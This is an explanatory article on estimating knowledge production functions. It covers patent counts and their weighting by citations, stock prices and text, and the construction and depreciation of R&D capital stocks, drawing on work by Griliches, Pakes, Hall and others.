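# Econometric knowledge production functions: estimating research output from research spending

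## What a knowledge production function is and how economists came to estimate one

A knowledge production function is an equation that relates new knowledge, or a proxy for it, to the money, researchers and earlier research used to produce it. Economists have estimated such equations since the 1950s for farms, firms, industries and whole countries. The practical aim is to find out how much more research output a firm or country gets if it spends, say, 10% more on research.

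Estimates of how much research yields depend on which result economists measure. Pakes and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, followed 121 American manufacturers from 1968 to 1975. They estimated that a firm that permanently raised its research spending by 10% applied for about 6% more patents. Griliches (1998), in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, recalls an earlier study of 883 manufacturers in which 10% more accumulated research was associated with about 0.7% more output. These figures are compatible because firms tend to patent early in a project, while their output depends mostly on labor and machines and only a little on research.

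### The vocabulary

A company's research and development, or R&D, is its spending on working out new products and methods. A pump maker's R&D includes the wages of the engineers who test a new impeller. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, divide R&D into basic research, applied research and development, and observe that spending generally grows as the work gets closer to commercial use. A patent is a government document that lets its holder exclude everyone else from making or using a specific new device or process for a set number of years. If the pump maker patents its impeller, it can sue a rival that copies it. The standard for getting a patent is not very high. Griliches (1990) reports in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* that the US office granted roughly two-thirds of applications during the 1970s.

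Total factor productivity (TFP) is output that measured labor, capital and materials do not account for. If the pump maker's inputs together grow by 2% in a year and its output grows by 5%, its TFP has grown by about 3%. Economists also call TFP the residual, and it also includes measurement errors.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, 10% more research brings about 5% more patents. Economists usually estimate an elasticity with a logarithmic regression, in which they take logarithms of the input and the output and fit the straight line closest to the data. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal percentage changes, so the slope of the line is the elasticity. Suppose three firms spend $1 million, $2 million and $4 million on research and receive 8, 12 and 18 patents. Each doubling of spending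 multiplies patents by 1.5, so the slope is about 0.58.

That is a cross-section estimate, because it compares different firms. A within-firm estimate uses only changes over time in each firm, such as whether the $1 million firm patents more once it spends $1.2 million. The two estimates can differ a good deal. A firm with gifted engineers may both spend more and patent more, and a comparison across firms then attributes to spending some patents that are due to the engineers' talent. The usual remedy is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each firm that accounts for everything about it that doesn't change over time. If the pump maker always files twice as many patents as its budget would predict, because its lawyers are keen to file, the constant absorbs the doubling, and the effect of research spending is estimated only from changes in the firm's patenting over time.

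A fixed effect does not correct for temporary changes that affect both research spending and results, such as a boom in orders for pumps. An economist then needs an instrument, a variable that shifts research spending and affects the outcome only through that spending. A research tax credit offered by one state but not its neighbor might work, provided the state did not introduce it in response to the boom.

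### Why the knowledge itself stays out of sight

These data don't include knowledge itself, because there is no common unit for adding up, for example, a better impeller and a new alloy. Pakes and Griliches drew a diagram with this unobserved knowledge at its center, which Griliches redrew in 1990. In the diagram, research spending, R, leads to a gain in economically valuable knowledge, which nobody observes. That gain leads to patents and to measurable benefits: productivity, profits and the firm's stock market value. Random influences enter at every stage, and the benefits also depend on measured factors other than research.

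The simplest equations that match the drawing are these:

gain = R + u

patents = a × gain + v

benefits = b × gain + e

The first line is the knowledge production function. It measures the gain in units of research spending, and u covers luck, changes in efficiency and informal tinkering missing from R&D budgets. In the second line, a is the average number of patents per unit of gain, and v is noise in patenting. For example, a firm may file on everything one year and keep its inventions secret the next. The third line relates benefits to the gain in the same way, and e covers everything else that affects them.

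Since the gain in knowledge can't be observed, economists have to substitute the first equation into the second, which gives patents = aR + au + v. When patents don't follow R&D, the cause may be u or v. Only v makes patents a worse indicator of knowledge, because u means the research went unusually well or badly, and patents correctly reflect that. So the correlation of patents with R&D understates the correlation of patents with knowledge.

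Suppose, for example, that a is 1 and that the variance across firms is 6 for research spending, 2 for u and 2 for v. Research spending then accounts for 60% of the variance in patents, and the unobserved gain, which includes both research spending and u, accounts for 80%. An economist who can compute only the 60% knows that the gain's share is at least that high.

Griliches reports that R&D accounts for a median of about 90% of the variance in patents across firms, but about 30% for changes over time within firms. The lower figure may mean that small budget changes have sporadic effects on invention, or that firms patent a different share of their inventions each year. Patent data alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

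The bound requires u, v and e to be independent of one another and research spending to be independent of u. The second condition is doubtful if a lucky year leads a firm to expand its laboratory. The noise in patenting must also be additive, as Griliches concedes in a footnote. If inventions varied randomly in value and patents counted some fraction of them regardless of value, R&D could predict the patent count very well even though the count carried little information about the value of what the firm had learned. The inequality would then fail. If firms patent mainly the inventions from which they expect most, the truth lies somewhere between this case and the additive one. The 0.9 is therefore good evidence that patents track inventive effort across firms, but weaker evidence that they track the value of that effort.

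The same hidden middle term, knowledge, creates a second difficulty. The 0.60 that Pakes and Griliches estimated is the product of two elasticities: the response of knowledge to research and the response of patents to knowledge. It could reflect diminishing returns to research, with an elasticity of 0.6, and patents that rise in proportion to new knowledge, or constant returns to research and patents that rise only 0.6% for each 1% increase in new knowledge.

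Benefits can in principle help separate u from v, because u affects them and v does not. If firms with more patents than their R&D predicts later earn more, the surplus patents reflect real discoveries. Ariel Pakes tried this test with stock market values and found no evidence that surplus patents had a significant effect on a firm's later valuation, according to Griliches's (1984) introduction to *R&D, Patents, and Productivity*. Under the model, this result points toward noise in patenting, although a large v and a small sample could also hide a real effect.

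Griliches himself called the diagram "a particularly American view" and noted that less neoclassical colleagues would dispute both the usefulness of a production function for knowledge and the assumption that causation runs in only one direction.

### The two equations that economists fit

In practice the three-line model gives way to one of two regressions. The first relates patents to R&D. The version that Pakes and Griliches settled on has this form:

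log patents = firm constant + time trend + w₀ × log R&D this year + w₁ × log R&D last year + … + w₅ × log R&D five years ago + error

The sum of the six w's is the elasticity of patents with respect to a lasting rise in research. The individual w's are meant to show how long research takes to produce a patentable result, but their estimates from the 121 firms were imprecise.

The second regression skips patents and goes straight to output:

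log output = firm constant + year effect + α × log labor + β × log capital + γ × log K + error

Here K is the R&D capital stock, the sum of past research spending minus depreciation, and γ is the elasticity of output with respect to K. Some economists first subtract the contributions of labor and capital from output growth, using each input's share of costs, and then regress the remainder, TFP growth, on the growth of K. This method avoids estimating α and β but requires assuming competitive markets and constant returns to scale.

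Multiplying an elasticity by the ratio of output to research capital gives a rate of return. A firm with an elasticity (γ) of 0.07 and research capital worth a quarter of its yearly output earns 0.07 × 4, or 28 cents a year, on an extra dollar of research capital, before depreciation. Firms differ widely in this ratio, so they cannot all have both the same elasticity and the same rate of return. Hall and colleagues think a common rate of return is the more sensible assumption in theory, but estimates that rely on it have been less stable. They also warn against treating the return as a "scientific constant", because it depends on what the firm does, what its competitors do and how the economy turns out, much of which nobody could foresee when the firm chose its projects.

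### From hybrid corn to matched patent records

The tradition began in the study of agriculture. By the early 1950s, US Department of Agriculture statistics showed farm output growing much faster than farm inputs, and Theodore Schultz at the University of Chicago credited the whole difference to public research. His student Zvi Griliches recalls in his 1998 introduction that he disliked models with large residuals that economists then renamed technical change. He wanted to measure what research contributed.

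His first case was hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) describes it as more a new method of innovating than a single invention, since breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Differences in profit explained much of this gap, as seed companies entered the largest markets first and farmers switched fastest where they gained the most per acre.

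Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, asked what society had earned on the research. Alston, Pardey and colleagues, in *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, approximate the yearly benefit as the proportional fall in the cost of producing a bushel, times the price, times the quantity. A 10% saving on a crop worth $1 billion comes to $100 million a year. Comparing such benefits with the research costs gave a social return that Diamond (2004), in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, puts at 40% a year. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2020), in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, note that Griliches doubted the usefulness of expressing the return as an internal rate of return here and also reported a ratio of benefits to costs. Arithmetic supports his doubt, since a dollar that compounds at 40% a year for 23 years becomes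 about $2,300.

A deeper objection is that hybrid corn was a famous success, so the return on it is a poor guide to the return on research in general, which includes projects that led nowhere. Heckman (2006), in *Contributions of Zvi Griliches*, dates this worry to shortly after the corn studies, and it pushed Griliches toward production functions, which relate total output to total research spending. In 1964 he added public spending on agricultural research and extension (advice to farmers) to a production function for American agriculture. He later counted this as the first estimate with a research variable. He attributed about a third of the growth in farm productivity between 1949 and 1959 to that spending. Together with the other sources he included, the spending accounted for the whole residual, and he later said that his work of this period had "overexplained" it.

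Others had already studied industrial research on a small scale. Jora Minasian related productivity growth to research in eighteen chemical firms, Edwin Mansfield studied ten chemical and petroleum firms, and Nestor Terleckyj compared industries. To get more data, Griliches began working in the mid-1960s to match confidential census records on R&D with the same firms' production figures. His study of 883 firms did not come out until 1980. When he tried to update it, he learned that the Census Bureau had accidentally erased the project's tapes.

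*Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (Griliches, 1979) gave the field its standard equation, which adds research capital to labor and ordinary capital. It also listed the problems with estimating that equation: research capital is hard to define, knowledge spreads between firms, the inputs move together, and past profits influence research as well as the reverse. Output is also hard to measure. Griliches imagines a faster photographic film that costs no more to make than the old one. If a space agency develops it and licenses it freely, measured productivity in the film industry does not rise, because statisticians record more rolls at the old price. If a private inventor patents the same film and charges a monopoly price, measured productivity rises by 250%. Estimates from such data reflect what inventors can charge for and can miss most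 of what users gain.

Research on patents developed separately from this work until the late 1970s. In the early 1950s, Jacob Schmookler tried to explain American productivity growth with patent counts and found little correlation. He came to treat patents as a measure of inventive effort, an input, which was valuable because broad statistics on R&D did not yet exist. By the 1970s more companies were publishing their R&D spending, their accounts were available on computer tape, and the Patent Office was computerizing its records. In 1978 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, began a project under Griliches to join the two sources. This was tedious because patent records named the owner, often a subsidiary, without a consistent company code, and mergers kept changing who owned what. The team wrote a program to match names and corrected its mistakes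 by hand. The resulting dataset covered about 900 firms from 1958 to 1978, and the first studies to use it, including the one by Pakes and Griliches, appeared in a conference volume in 1984.

To estimate a knowledge production function today, a researcher first chooses an output to count and combines years of spending into a single measure of research. The researcher then decides whether to compare firms or follow each one over time, and fits the equation. The first estimates will probably be biased, so the researcher has to look for biases and, if possible, find changes in research spending that came from a tax rule or a subsidy cut-off and were unrelated to the firm's prospects. The remaining steps are to estimate the effects on other firms and add up the results for industries and economies.

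## Measuring research output with patents

Productivity and profits are the measurable outputs closest to what people ultimately want from research, but they respond to it slowly and depend on much else. Stock prices respond immediately to news about a firm's research, but also to unrelated news. Counting innovations requires someone to decide what qualifies as one, and Griliches thought such counts too subjective to interpret with confidence. Patents cover most industries over long periods, and an outside examiner has checked each one for novelty. Pakes and Griliches point out that because firms apply for patents early in a project, economists can also use them to estimate separately how long research takes to yield an invention and how long the invention takes to earn a return.

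### What goes into a count

Patents measure research output better when counted by application date than by grant date, because the application date is closer to the research and doesn't depend on how busy the patent office was. Griliches, Pakes and Hall (1986) tabulated the delays in *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity*. By the end of the year after filing, the office had granted 11% of the successful US applications from 1969, over 40% of those from the mid-1970s, and 22% of those from 1979. Counting by grant date would make these changes in processing speed look like changes in invention.

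Counting patents by application date makes recent years look too low, because many of their patents are still pending. About 97% of eventual grants came within four years of application, so the last few years of any dataset need to be corrected or dropped. *Market value and patent citations* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2005) used grants up to 1995 and multiplied the 1994 counts by 1.166 to allow for patents not yet granted.

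The number of US patents granted fell during most of the 1970s, but Griliches found that total applications hardly fell. The decline in grants misled some observers into concluding that the country was running out of inventions. Grants followed the number of patent examiners, with an elasticity of about one, and dipped sharply in 1979 because the patent office had no money to print the patents it had approved. Grant counts are also hard to compare between countries. In the 1970s France granted over 90% of applications and Germany about 35%, so a German patent had passed a much stricter test.

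Researchers must then match patents to firms, which remained laborious after the NBER's first attempt. Hall and her coauthors tried to match more than 100,000 owners' names, full of misspellings and abbreviations, to about 6,000 manufacturers and 30,000 subsidiaries. They succeeded for between 50% and 65% of the patents that American corporations received, depending on the year. They used ownership as of 1989, and a check on semiconductor companies showed that some firms' totals were 5 to 15% too low, mainly because subsidiaries had changed hands after 1989.

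Assigning patents to industries is harder, because patent offices classify inventions by how they work. One US subclass contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. In Griliches's example, a plow invented by a chemical company belongs to chemicals if the question is what chemical research yields, to farm equipment if it is who will make the plow, and to agriculture if it is whose productivity will rise. An early official conversion table put all engine patents under both cars and aircraft, so Japan appeared to be patenting aircraft technology at a remarkable rate even though it had only a rudimentary aircraft industry.

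Even a perfect match leaves differences in the propensity to patent, which is the number of patents a firm or industry takes out for a given amount of research. Car and aircraft makers take out far fewer patents than expected from their R&D budgets, partly because governments fund much of their research. Makers of screws, nuts and bolts have many patents per research dollar because they report almost no R&D but still patent occasionally. Drug companies rate patents as more effective than any other industry does, yet they get fewer patents per research dollar than paper companies. Good protection makes research more profitable, so it raises research spending as well as the number of patents. The ratio of patents to research spending is therefore a poor guide both to how well patents work and to how productive the laboratories are. Comparing firms within an industry reduces the problem, and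 fixed effects remove any part of it that is permanent.

### How unequal patents are

A patent count gives a minor improvement to a valve the same weight as the first body scanner. This matters because patents vary so widely in value that the differences don't average out over a few dozen of them.

The most detailed direct evidence in Griliches's review is from 1957, when Barkev Sanders and associates wrote to the owners of a 2% sample of the US patents issued in 1938, 1948 and 1952. More than half of those who replied had used the patent commercially at some point. Only about a fifth of the relevant responses were for patents then in use with a reported gain, and among these the mean gain was $577,000 and the median about $25,000. When Griliches included the patents that had earned nothing, lost money or not yet been used, the mean fell to about $112,000 and the median to around zero.

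F. M. Scherer fitted a Pareto distribution to these answers. In such a distribution, the share of patents worth more than a given amount falls as a fixed power of that amount, and Scherer's exponent was about 0.5. Patents worth over $1 million are then a tenth as common as patents worth over $10,000. The most valuable patent is typically worth about 10,000 times the minimum in a sample of 100, and about a million times the minimum in a sample of 1,000. The average therefore keeps rising as the sample grows, because larger samples include more valuable patents. The fitted curve can't hold at its far end, since no patent is worth more than the world economy, but over the range that economists actually sample, the law of large numbers would be of little help.

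Renewal fees provide evidence of what patents are worth that doesn't rely on owners' memories. In many countries the owner must pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force. If the fee for the tenth year is $200, an owner who pays it presumably expects another year of protection to be worth at least $200, and one who lets the patent lapse expects less. Economists can use the fee at each age and the share of owners who stop paying to work out how the value of protection varies across patents. In European data, about half of all patents were still in force after ten years, and about 10% lasted the full term. Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes estimated that patent rights in France and Britain were worth an average of about $7,000 per application, and that 5 to 10% of patents accounted for half of the total value.

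These figures are much lower than the ones from 1957 because they measure something narrower. The owners in 1957 reported what they had gained from the invention, while a renewal decision depends only on what the legal right adds, over and above being first or keeping a secret. The renewal method also can't see the top of the distribution. An owner who pays every fee has shown only that the patent was worth more than some rather low fees, whether it was worth $5,000 or $50 million, so the economist has to assume a shape for the upper tail. The half of all value in 5 to 10% of patents depends partly on that assumption. That most patents are worth little does not, since so many owners decline to pay even small sums. (The same data show how fast a patent loses its value, which matters for building a stock of research capital.)

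Griliches worked out what this inequality does to a count. Suppose that a firm's yearly number of patents varies randomly around an average λ, with a variance also equal to λ, and that each patent's value is an independent draw with mean m. Let τ be the standard deviation of value divided by its mean. Then:

variance of the year's total value = λm²(1 + τ²)

part due to the number of patents = λm²

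share due to the number of patents = 1 / (1 + τ²)

Renewal studies put τ between 2 and 3.6. At 3.6 the number of patents accounts for about 7% of the variance in their total value, and at 2 it accounts for 20%. The 1957 answers suggest something worse. If values were lognormal with a mean of $577,000 and a median of $25,000, τ would be about 23 and the share about 0.2%. (Griliches gives 2.5 for this ratio, but that is the standard deviation of the logarithm of value.)

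All this applies to comparisons between years at one firm. Patent counts track value much better across firms that differ greatly in size. Suppose that firms' average yearly patents have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 30, and that every firm draws its patents from the same distribution of values. Even with τ at 3.6, counts then account for about 84% of the variance in total value, because a firm that files 100 patents a year will nearly always produce more value than a firm that files 5. Counts can therefore be used to compare I.B.M. with a small toolmaker, but a rise from 12 patents to 15 at the toolmaker is very weak evidence that the value of its output rose.

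### Weighting by citations

The usual remedy is to give more weight to patents that later patents cite. A US patent lists earlier patents on its front page, and the list has legal force because the new patent can't claim what the cited ones already disclosed. The applicant has to disclose relevant earlier work, and the examiner makes the final decision about what to list. If companies keep spending money on inventions that build on a patent, it was probably worth something. Researchers can also use citations to trace how knowledge moves between inventors, but citations only have to be related to value to be useful as weights.

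Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested this on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. The test needed a measure of value that owed nothing to patents. Trajtenberg had data on the prices and features of the scanners on sale in the United States and on which ones hospitals bought. From these he estimated how much hospitals would pay for a faster scan or a sharper image, and then how much better off each year's new models made them. He also found 456 scanner patents and gave each a weight of one plus the number of times that later scanner patents cited it:

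weighted count for a year = sum over its patents of (1 + citations)

From 1973 to 1982, simple patent counts had almost no correlation with the gains to hospitals, while weighted counts of the manufacturers' own patents had a correlation of up to about 0.75. Simple counts did follow the manufacturers' R&D spending, with a correlation of 0.93 at a lag of five months, which suggests that they measure effort. For example, inventors applied for 21 patents in 1974 and 115 in 1977, but the improvements of 1974 were worth about $6.9 billion in 1982 dollars and those of 1977 about $1 billion. The weighted counts for the two years were 199 and 260, which removed most of the error but still ranked 1977 above 1974.

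Trajtenberg also tried raising each patent's citations to a power before adding them up. The fit was best at powers of 1.1 to 1.3, so a patent's twentieth citation seems to indicate more additional value than its second. However, he had only ten yearly observations on one technology, and he chose the lags and powers that gave the highest correlations. He showed that the older patents had more citations than their age alone would explain. But citations and gains both fell as the technology matured, so they would correlate even if citations did not measure gains.

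Hall and her coauthors tested citations on thousands of manufacturers, using stock market value as the yardstick. Their dependent variable is Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the value of its physical assets, so a q of 2 means that investors pay twice what the buildings, machines and other such assets are worth. They fitted:

log q = year effect + log(1 + γ₁ × R&D/assets + γ₂ × patents/R&D + γ₃ × citations/patents) + error

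R&D, patents and citations are all depreciated stocks. The three ratios separate how much research a firm does, how many patents it gets from that research, and how often other patents cite them. One more patent per million dollars of R&D went with about 2% more market value, and one more citation per patent with about 3% more. The premium was concentrated at the top:

| Average citations per patent | Market value compared with firms averaging under 5 |
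|---|---|
| 5–6 | no difference |
| 7–10 | about 10% higher |
| 11–20 | about 35% higher |
| over 20 | about 54% higher |

This agrees with the scanner result that high citation counts should get more than proportional weight. The regressions have no fixed effects for firms, so good management could raise both citations and share prices, and the result does not show that a citation adds 3% to a company's value. R&D spending predicted market value better than patents or citations did when each was used alone, but citations add information about which firms got more than usual out of their research.

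Owners' valuations support the same conclusion. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions* (Harhoff and colleagues, 1999) obtained estimates of value for 964 inventions whose German patents the owners had renewed to full term. Later patents cited these patents significantly more often than those that had lapsed early.

The main practical difficulty is that citations take decades to arrive. To correct for this, Hall and colleagues estimated what share of a patent's citations over 30 years normally comes in each year after the grant, then divided each patent's citations so far by the share expected by its age. If patents usually have a quarter of their lifetime citations after four years, a four-year-old patent with 5 citations gets an estimate of 20. A patent with no citations gets an estimate of zero, however young it is. The method also assumes that the timing of citations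 is the same across generations of patents and for both highly and rarely cited ones.

Consider two imaginary pump makers. Ash's patents are ten years old and Birch's are three.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 12 | 5 |
| Citations so far | 12 | 9 |
| Share of lifetime citations normally received by this age | 60% | 15% |
| Estimated lifetime citations | 20 | 60 |
| Weighted count (patents + lifetime citations) | 32 | 65 |

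Ash leads 12 to 5 on the raw count, and would still lead 24 to 14 if the economist added only the citations received so far. After the correction for age, Birch leads by two to one. But if seven of Birch's nine citations belong to a single patent, removing that patent leaves Birch with four patents and about 13 expected citations, a score of 17, and Ash leads again. Such sensitivity to one patent is to be expected when patent values are skewed. The weighted ranking may well be right, but it depends on that patent and on the assumed 15%, so an economist should report how the ranking changes without the patent and with other percentages.

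### Stock prices and text as weights

Investors seem to learn what a patent is worth long before other patents cite it. Hall and her coauthors split each firm's citations into the part that its earlier citations predicted and the part they did not. The unpredicted part had a coefficient about four times as large, even though those citations came after the market had set the price. This suggests measuring a patent's value directly from the market price.

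In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated the value of patents issued to US firms between 1926 and 2010 from the response of share prices to news about each patent. If a company worth $1 billion gains 0.2% more than the market when it receives a patent, investors have added $2 million to its value. But most share price movements have nothing to do with patents. Griliches had estimated that news about a firm's current patents could account for only about 1% of the yearly variance in its market value, so the estimates depend on using a short period around the announcement and a good statistical model of the remaining noise. Prices also respond only to what investors didn't already expect. If investors were nearly certain that the patent office would grant a valuable patent, the price already reflected its value and moves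 very little when the patent is granted.

The resulting values are higher for patents that later receive more citations, and Kogan and colleagues report that they are considerably more closely related to the firm's growth than citation-weighted counts. The values measure private value, which includes profit from keeping rivals out. A patent on a small change to a drug may be very valuable to its owner even if other chemists learn nothing from it. The method is therefore better suited to estimating what research earns for listed companies than what society gains from it. It cannot value patents owned by universities, private companies or individual inventors, because these owners have no share price.

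A third kind of weight uses the wording of the patents. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, look for patents whose text is unlike earlier patents and like later ones, because a patent that introduces a new line of work should use terms that were rare before it and common afterwards. Patents that score highly go on to receive more citations, and the score correlates strongly with market value. Text has an advantage for historical work because it doesn't need complete citation records, and the citation data that Hall and her coauthors used begin only in the mid-1970s. As with citations, though, a patent can't be scored until later patents exist. A patent can also score highly because its industry has renamed something it already makes. A language model that compares meanings instead of words could reduce this error, but its scores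 would also need to be checked against citations and market value.

Those checks are less independent than they look, because economists have validated text scores against citations and market values, stock-price weights against citations, and citations against market values. If all three measures favor fashionable fields, they will agree with one another and still mismeasure value. The scanner study and the surveys of owners are therefore more useful than their size suggests, since they compare citations with evidence other than these measures.

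### When patents follow law or strategy

Weighting doesn't help if firms have changed their reasons for patenting. Some patterns in the data should make an economist suspect that a patent series reflects legal rules or business tactics more than invention:

- Grants change while applications don't, as in the United States in the 1970s.
- Patents per research dollar jump after a change in the law. In the sample that Hall and her coauthors used, they fell for a decade and then rose markedly from 1986–87, soon after the United States had strengthened patent rights. A smaller case is the drug industry of 1968–75, which alone escaped a decline in patents relative to R&D. Pakes and Griliches note that the Patent Office had by then relaxed its procedures for patents on natural substances.
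- Investors reward the number of patents and care little about how good they are. In computers and communications, an additional patent per research dollar raised market value about twice as much as in the average industry, but additional citations had only a small effect. A product in that industry may need technology from several firms' patents, so companies collect patents to trade licenses with one another. In drugs, where one patent can protect a whole product, both effects were well above average.
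- Many of the citations come from the firm's own later patents. For a company with a small portfolio this is a good sign, since it suggests that the company is building on its own discoveries, and investors valued such citations more than others. The premium disappeared at about 1,000 patents. A firm with that many will often cite itself by chance, and may have a legal department that likes to.
- One application turns into several patents. US rules let applicants divide and continue an application, so the count can rise without a further invention. About a quarter of US patents involve a continuation, and up to half in biotechnology.
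- Patents become scarcer and more valuable at the same time. Between 1965 and 1975 the number of patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany, but Schankerman and Pakes estimated from renewals that the total value of patent rights per scientist was stable in Britain and Germany and fell only slightly in France. Inventors had probably stopped applying for patents on their least promising ideas.

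## Turning yearly research spending into a stock of research capital

Patents give an economist a yearly measure of what research produces, but each year's output depends on research done over many years. The pump maker's sales this year may depend on an impeller it designed six years ago and an alloy it tested last spring, but not on a valve that a rival has since made obsolete. To explain this year's output, the economist has to combine many years of spending into one number and decide how much weight to give the older years.

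### The perpetual inventory method

Almost all the studies that Hall and colleagues reviewed add up research in the way economists add up machines:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + R(t)

K(t) is the R&D capital stock at the end of year t, R(t) is that year's research spending in constant prices, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that loses its value each year. With δ at 15%, a dollar of research counts as 85 cents after one year and about 20 cents after ten.

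The formula needs a starting value, because company records rarely go back to the first research a firm ever did. The usual solution is to assume that spending had been growing at a steady rate g for a long time, so that the stock was growing at g too. Each year's spending then has to replace what depreciates, δK, and add gK on top. So R = (g + δ)K, and the stock at the start of the first recorded year is:

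starting stock = R / (g + δ)

Suppose the pump maker spends $100 million in its first recorded year and its spending grows by 5% a year. At a depreciation rate of 15%, its starting stock is $100 million/0.20, or $500 million. At 25%, it is $100 million/0.30, or about $333 million.

Economists have to guess how fast research spending grew before the records begin. Some use the firm's later research growth, some use the growth of its output, and some pick 3% or 5%. A wrong guess matters less as time passes. If the economist assumes 3% for the pump maker, the starting stock is 556 instead of 500, but at 15% depreciation only 11 of the extra 56 remains after ten years, when the true stock is over 800. In short datasets the error has less time to shrink. Studies with longer spending records found somewhat higher elasticities within firms, though not across them.

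### Why depreciation affects the return but hardly affects the elasticity

Taking logarithms of the steady-growth formula gives:

log K = log R − log(g + δ)

Raising δ from 15% to 25% changes the last term by the same amount in every year, so log K falls by a constant. The firm's fixed effect absorbs this constant, so the estimated output elasticity, γ, is the same at either rate.

Without fixed effects, the result holds approximately. Firms whose research spending grows at different rates have different values of log(g + δ), but these differences are small compared with the differences in their spending. Several teams have tried depreciation rates from about 8% to 25% and found little or no change in the estimated effect of research.

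The rate of return does depend on δ, because it varies inversely with the size of the stock:

gross return = γ × Y / K

net return = γ × Y / K − δ

Suppose the pump maker's output Y is 2,000 and γ is 0.08, so that γY is 160. Dividing this by the stock of research capital gives a marginal product of 0.32 if the stock is 500, or about 0.48 if it is 333.

| | δ = 15% | δ = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 500 | 333 |
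| Depreciation during the year | 75 | 83 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 525 | 350 |
| Growth of the stock | 5% | 5% |
| Gross return | 32% | 48% |
| Net return | 17% | 23% |

This firm's research looks more profitable when it wears out faster because the same 160 of output now comes from a smaller stock. Substituting R/(g + δ) for K gives a net return of 8% + 0.6δ, so each extra percentage point of depreciation adds 0.6 points. For a firm whose γY is less than its yearly research spending, faster depreciation would lower the net return.

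Some economists avoid building a stock by regressing productivity growth on the ratio of R&D to output and interpreting the coefficient as a gross return. This assumes that research does not depreciate (δ = 0). At 15% depreciation, 75 of the pump maker's 100 in R&D spending replaces old research, so its stock grows by 25. Counting all 100 as new capital would turn a true gross return of 32% into an estimate of 8%. Hall and colleagues derive this bias and observe that it seems to have gone unnoticed in the literature.

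### Estimates of the depreciation rate

Firms rarely sell used research, so economists have no resale prices from which to estimate how fast it loses value. They could in principle estimate this from how the effect of a year's research fades, but research budgets change too little from year to year. In Hall's American data, the logarithm of a firm's R&D has a correlation of 0.99 with its value a year earlier, so it is almost impossible to tell whether this year's output owes more to last year's research or to research from five years ago.

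Patent renewals offer one way to estimate the depreciation rate, since owners give up their patents sooner when protection loses value faster. Derek Bosworth estimated a rate of 10 to 15% this way, while Pakes and Schankerman estimated 25%. Both figures describe how fast patent rights lose value, but the knowledge itself can stay useful for longer.

Bronwyn Hall (2007), in a paper subtitled *The Depreciation Problem*, used share prices to estimate how fast research capital depreciates. Hall built research stocks for American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003, assuming 15% annual depreciation, and estimated how much investors paid for a dollar of this capital compared with a dollar of buildings and machines. If firms invest sensibly and markets price both assets correctly, investors should pay the same for each. Under those assumptions, if they pay less for the research dollar, the 15% stock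 must be too large and true depreciation must be faster. For example, if investors value research capital at half the price of physical capital, research grows by 5% a year and physical capital depreciates at 10%, Hall's formula gives a depreciation rate for research capital of about 27%, which is also roughly the average for the whole period.

Hall then estimated depreciation for the same firms from their production functions. A firm that minimizes its costs should spend on research and on machines in proportion to what each contributes to output. From the two elasticities Hall could work out what research capital must cost the firm per year, and from that cost how fast the capital must depreciate. The results were very different, as a summary in Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, makes clear:

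| Industry | Rate implied by market value | Rate implied by production function |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and medical instruments | 15% | −11% |
| Chemicals | 19% | −2% |
| Computers and scientific instruments | 31% | −5% |
| Metals and machinery | 32% | −2% |
| Electrical equipment | 36% | −3% |

A negative rate means that old research gains value each year, which is hard to believe of a computer company. Hall's explanation is that firms invested heavily in research in the 1970s and early 1980s because they expected it to become more productive, although it did little for current output. The calculation treats this heavy spending as evidence that research capital costs little to hold, and therefore that it depreciates slowly. The market-value figures are biased upward if the research stock is measured with error or investors consider research riskier than machines, because investors will then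 appear to pay less for research. The order of the industries in the market-value column is more believable than the levels, since drug companies have long product cycles and strong patents. In computers the estimate reached almost 50% in the mid-1980s, when the personal computer was driving older manufacturers out of business.

Li and Hall's own method needs only data on research spending and industry output. Their model assumes that research raises an industry's profit rate with diminishing returns, and that this effect starts two years after the money is spent and then fades at a yearly depreciation rate δ. It also assumes that firms spend until the last dollar of research brings in a dollar of discounted profit. Li and Hall choose the δ that brings the spending predicted by this rule closest to actual spending. For American industries from 1987 to 2007, they estimated depreciation rates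 of 11% for pharmaceuticals, 23% for semiconductors, 31% for software and 73% for motor vehicles.

These estimates assume that research earns a return of 8.9%, the average for all corporate assets. Li and Hall note that American carmakers lost money in this period. With an assumed return of 1%, the estimate for motor vehicles drops from 73% to 12%, and for aerospace from 34% to 6%. Research that earned little and research that became obsolete quickly look much the same in the data, so economists have to assume either the return or the depreciation rate to estimate the other.

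Other industry studies disagree just as widely. Jeffrey Bernstein and Theofanis Mamuneas put depreciation in chemicals at 18% a year, while Ning Huang and Erwin Diewert put it at 1%. For pharmaceuticals, Li and Hall list earlier estimates of 41% and 88 to 100%. Asking companies has not settled the matter either. Britain's statistical office surveyed 1,701 firms in 2011 and 2012 and found a median useful life of six years for research, but when the same person answered twice for the same company, the answers differed by an average of 3.9 years. The office adopted a depreciation rate of 16% for every industry.

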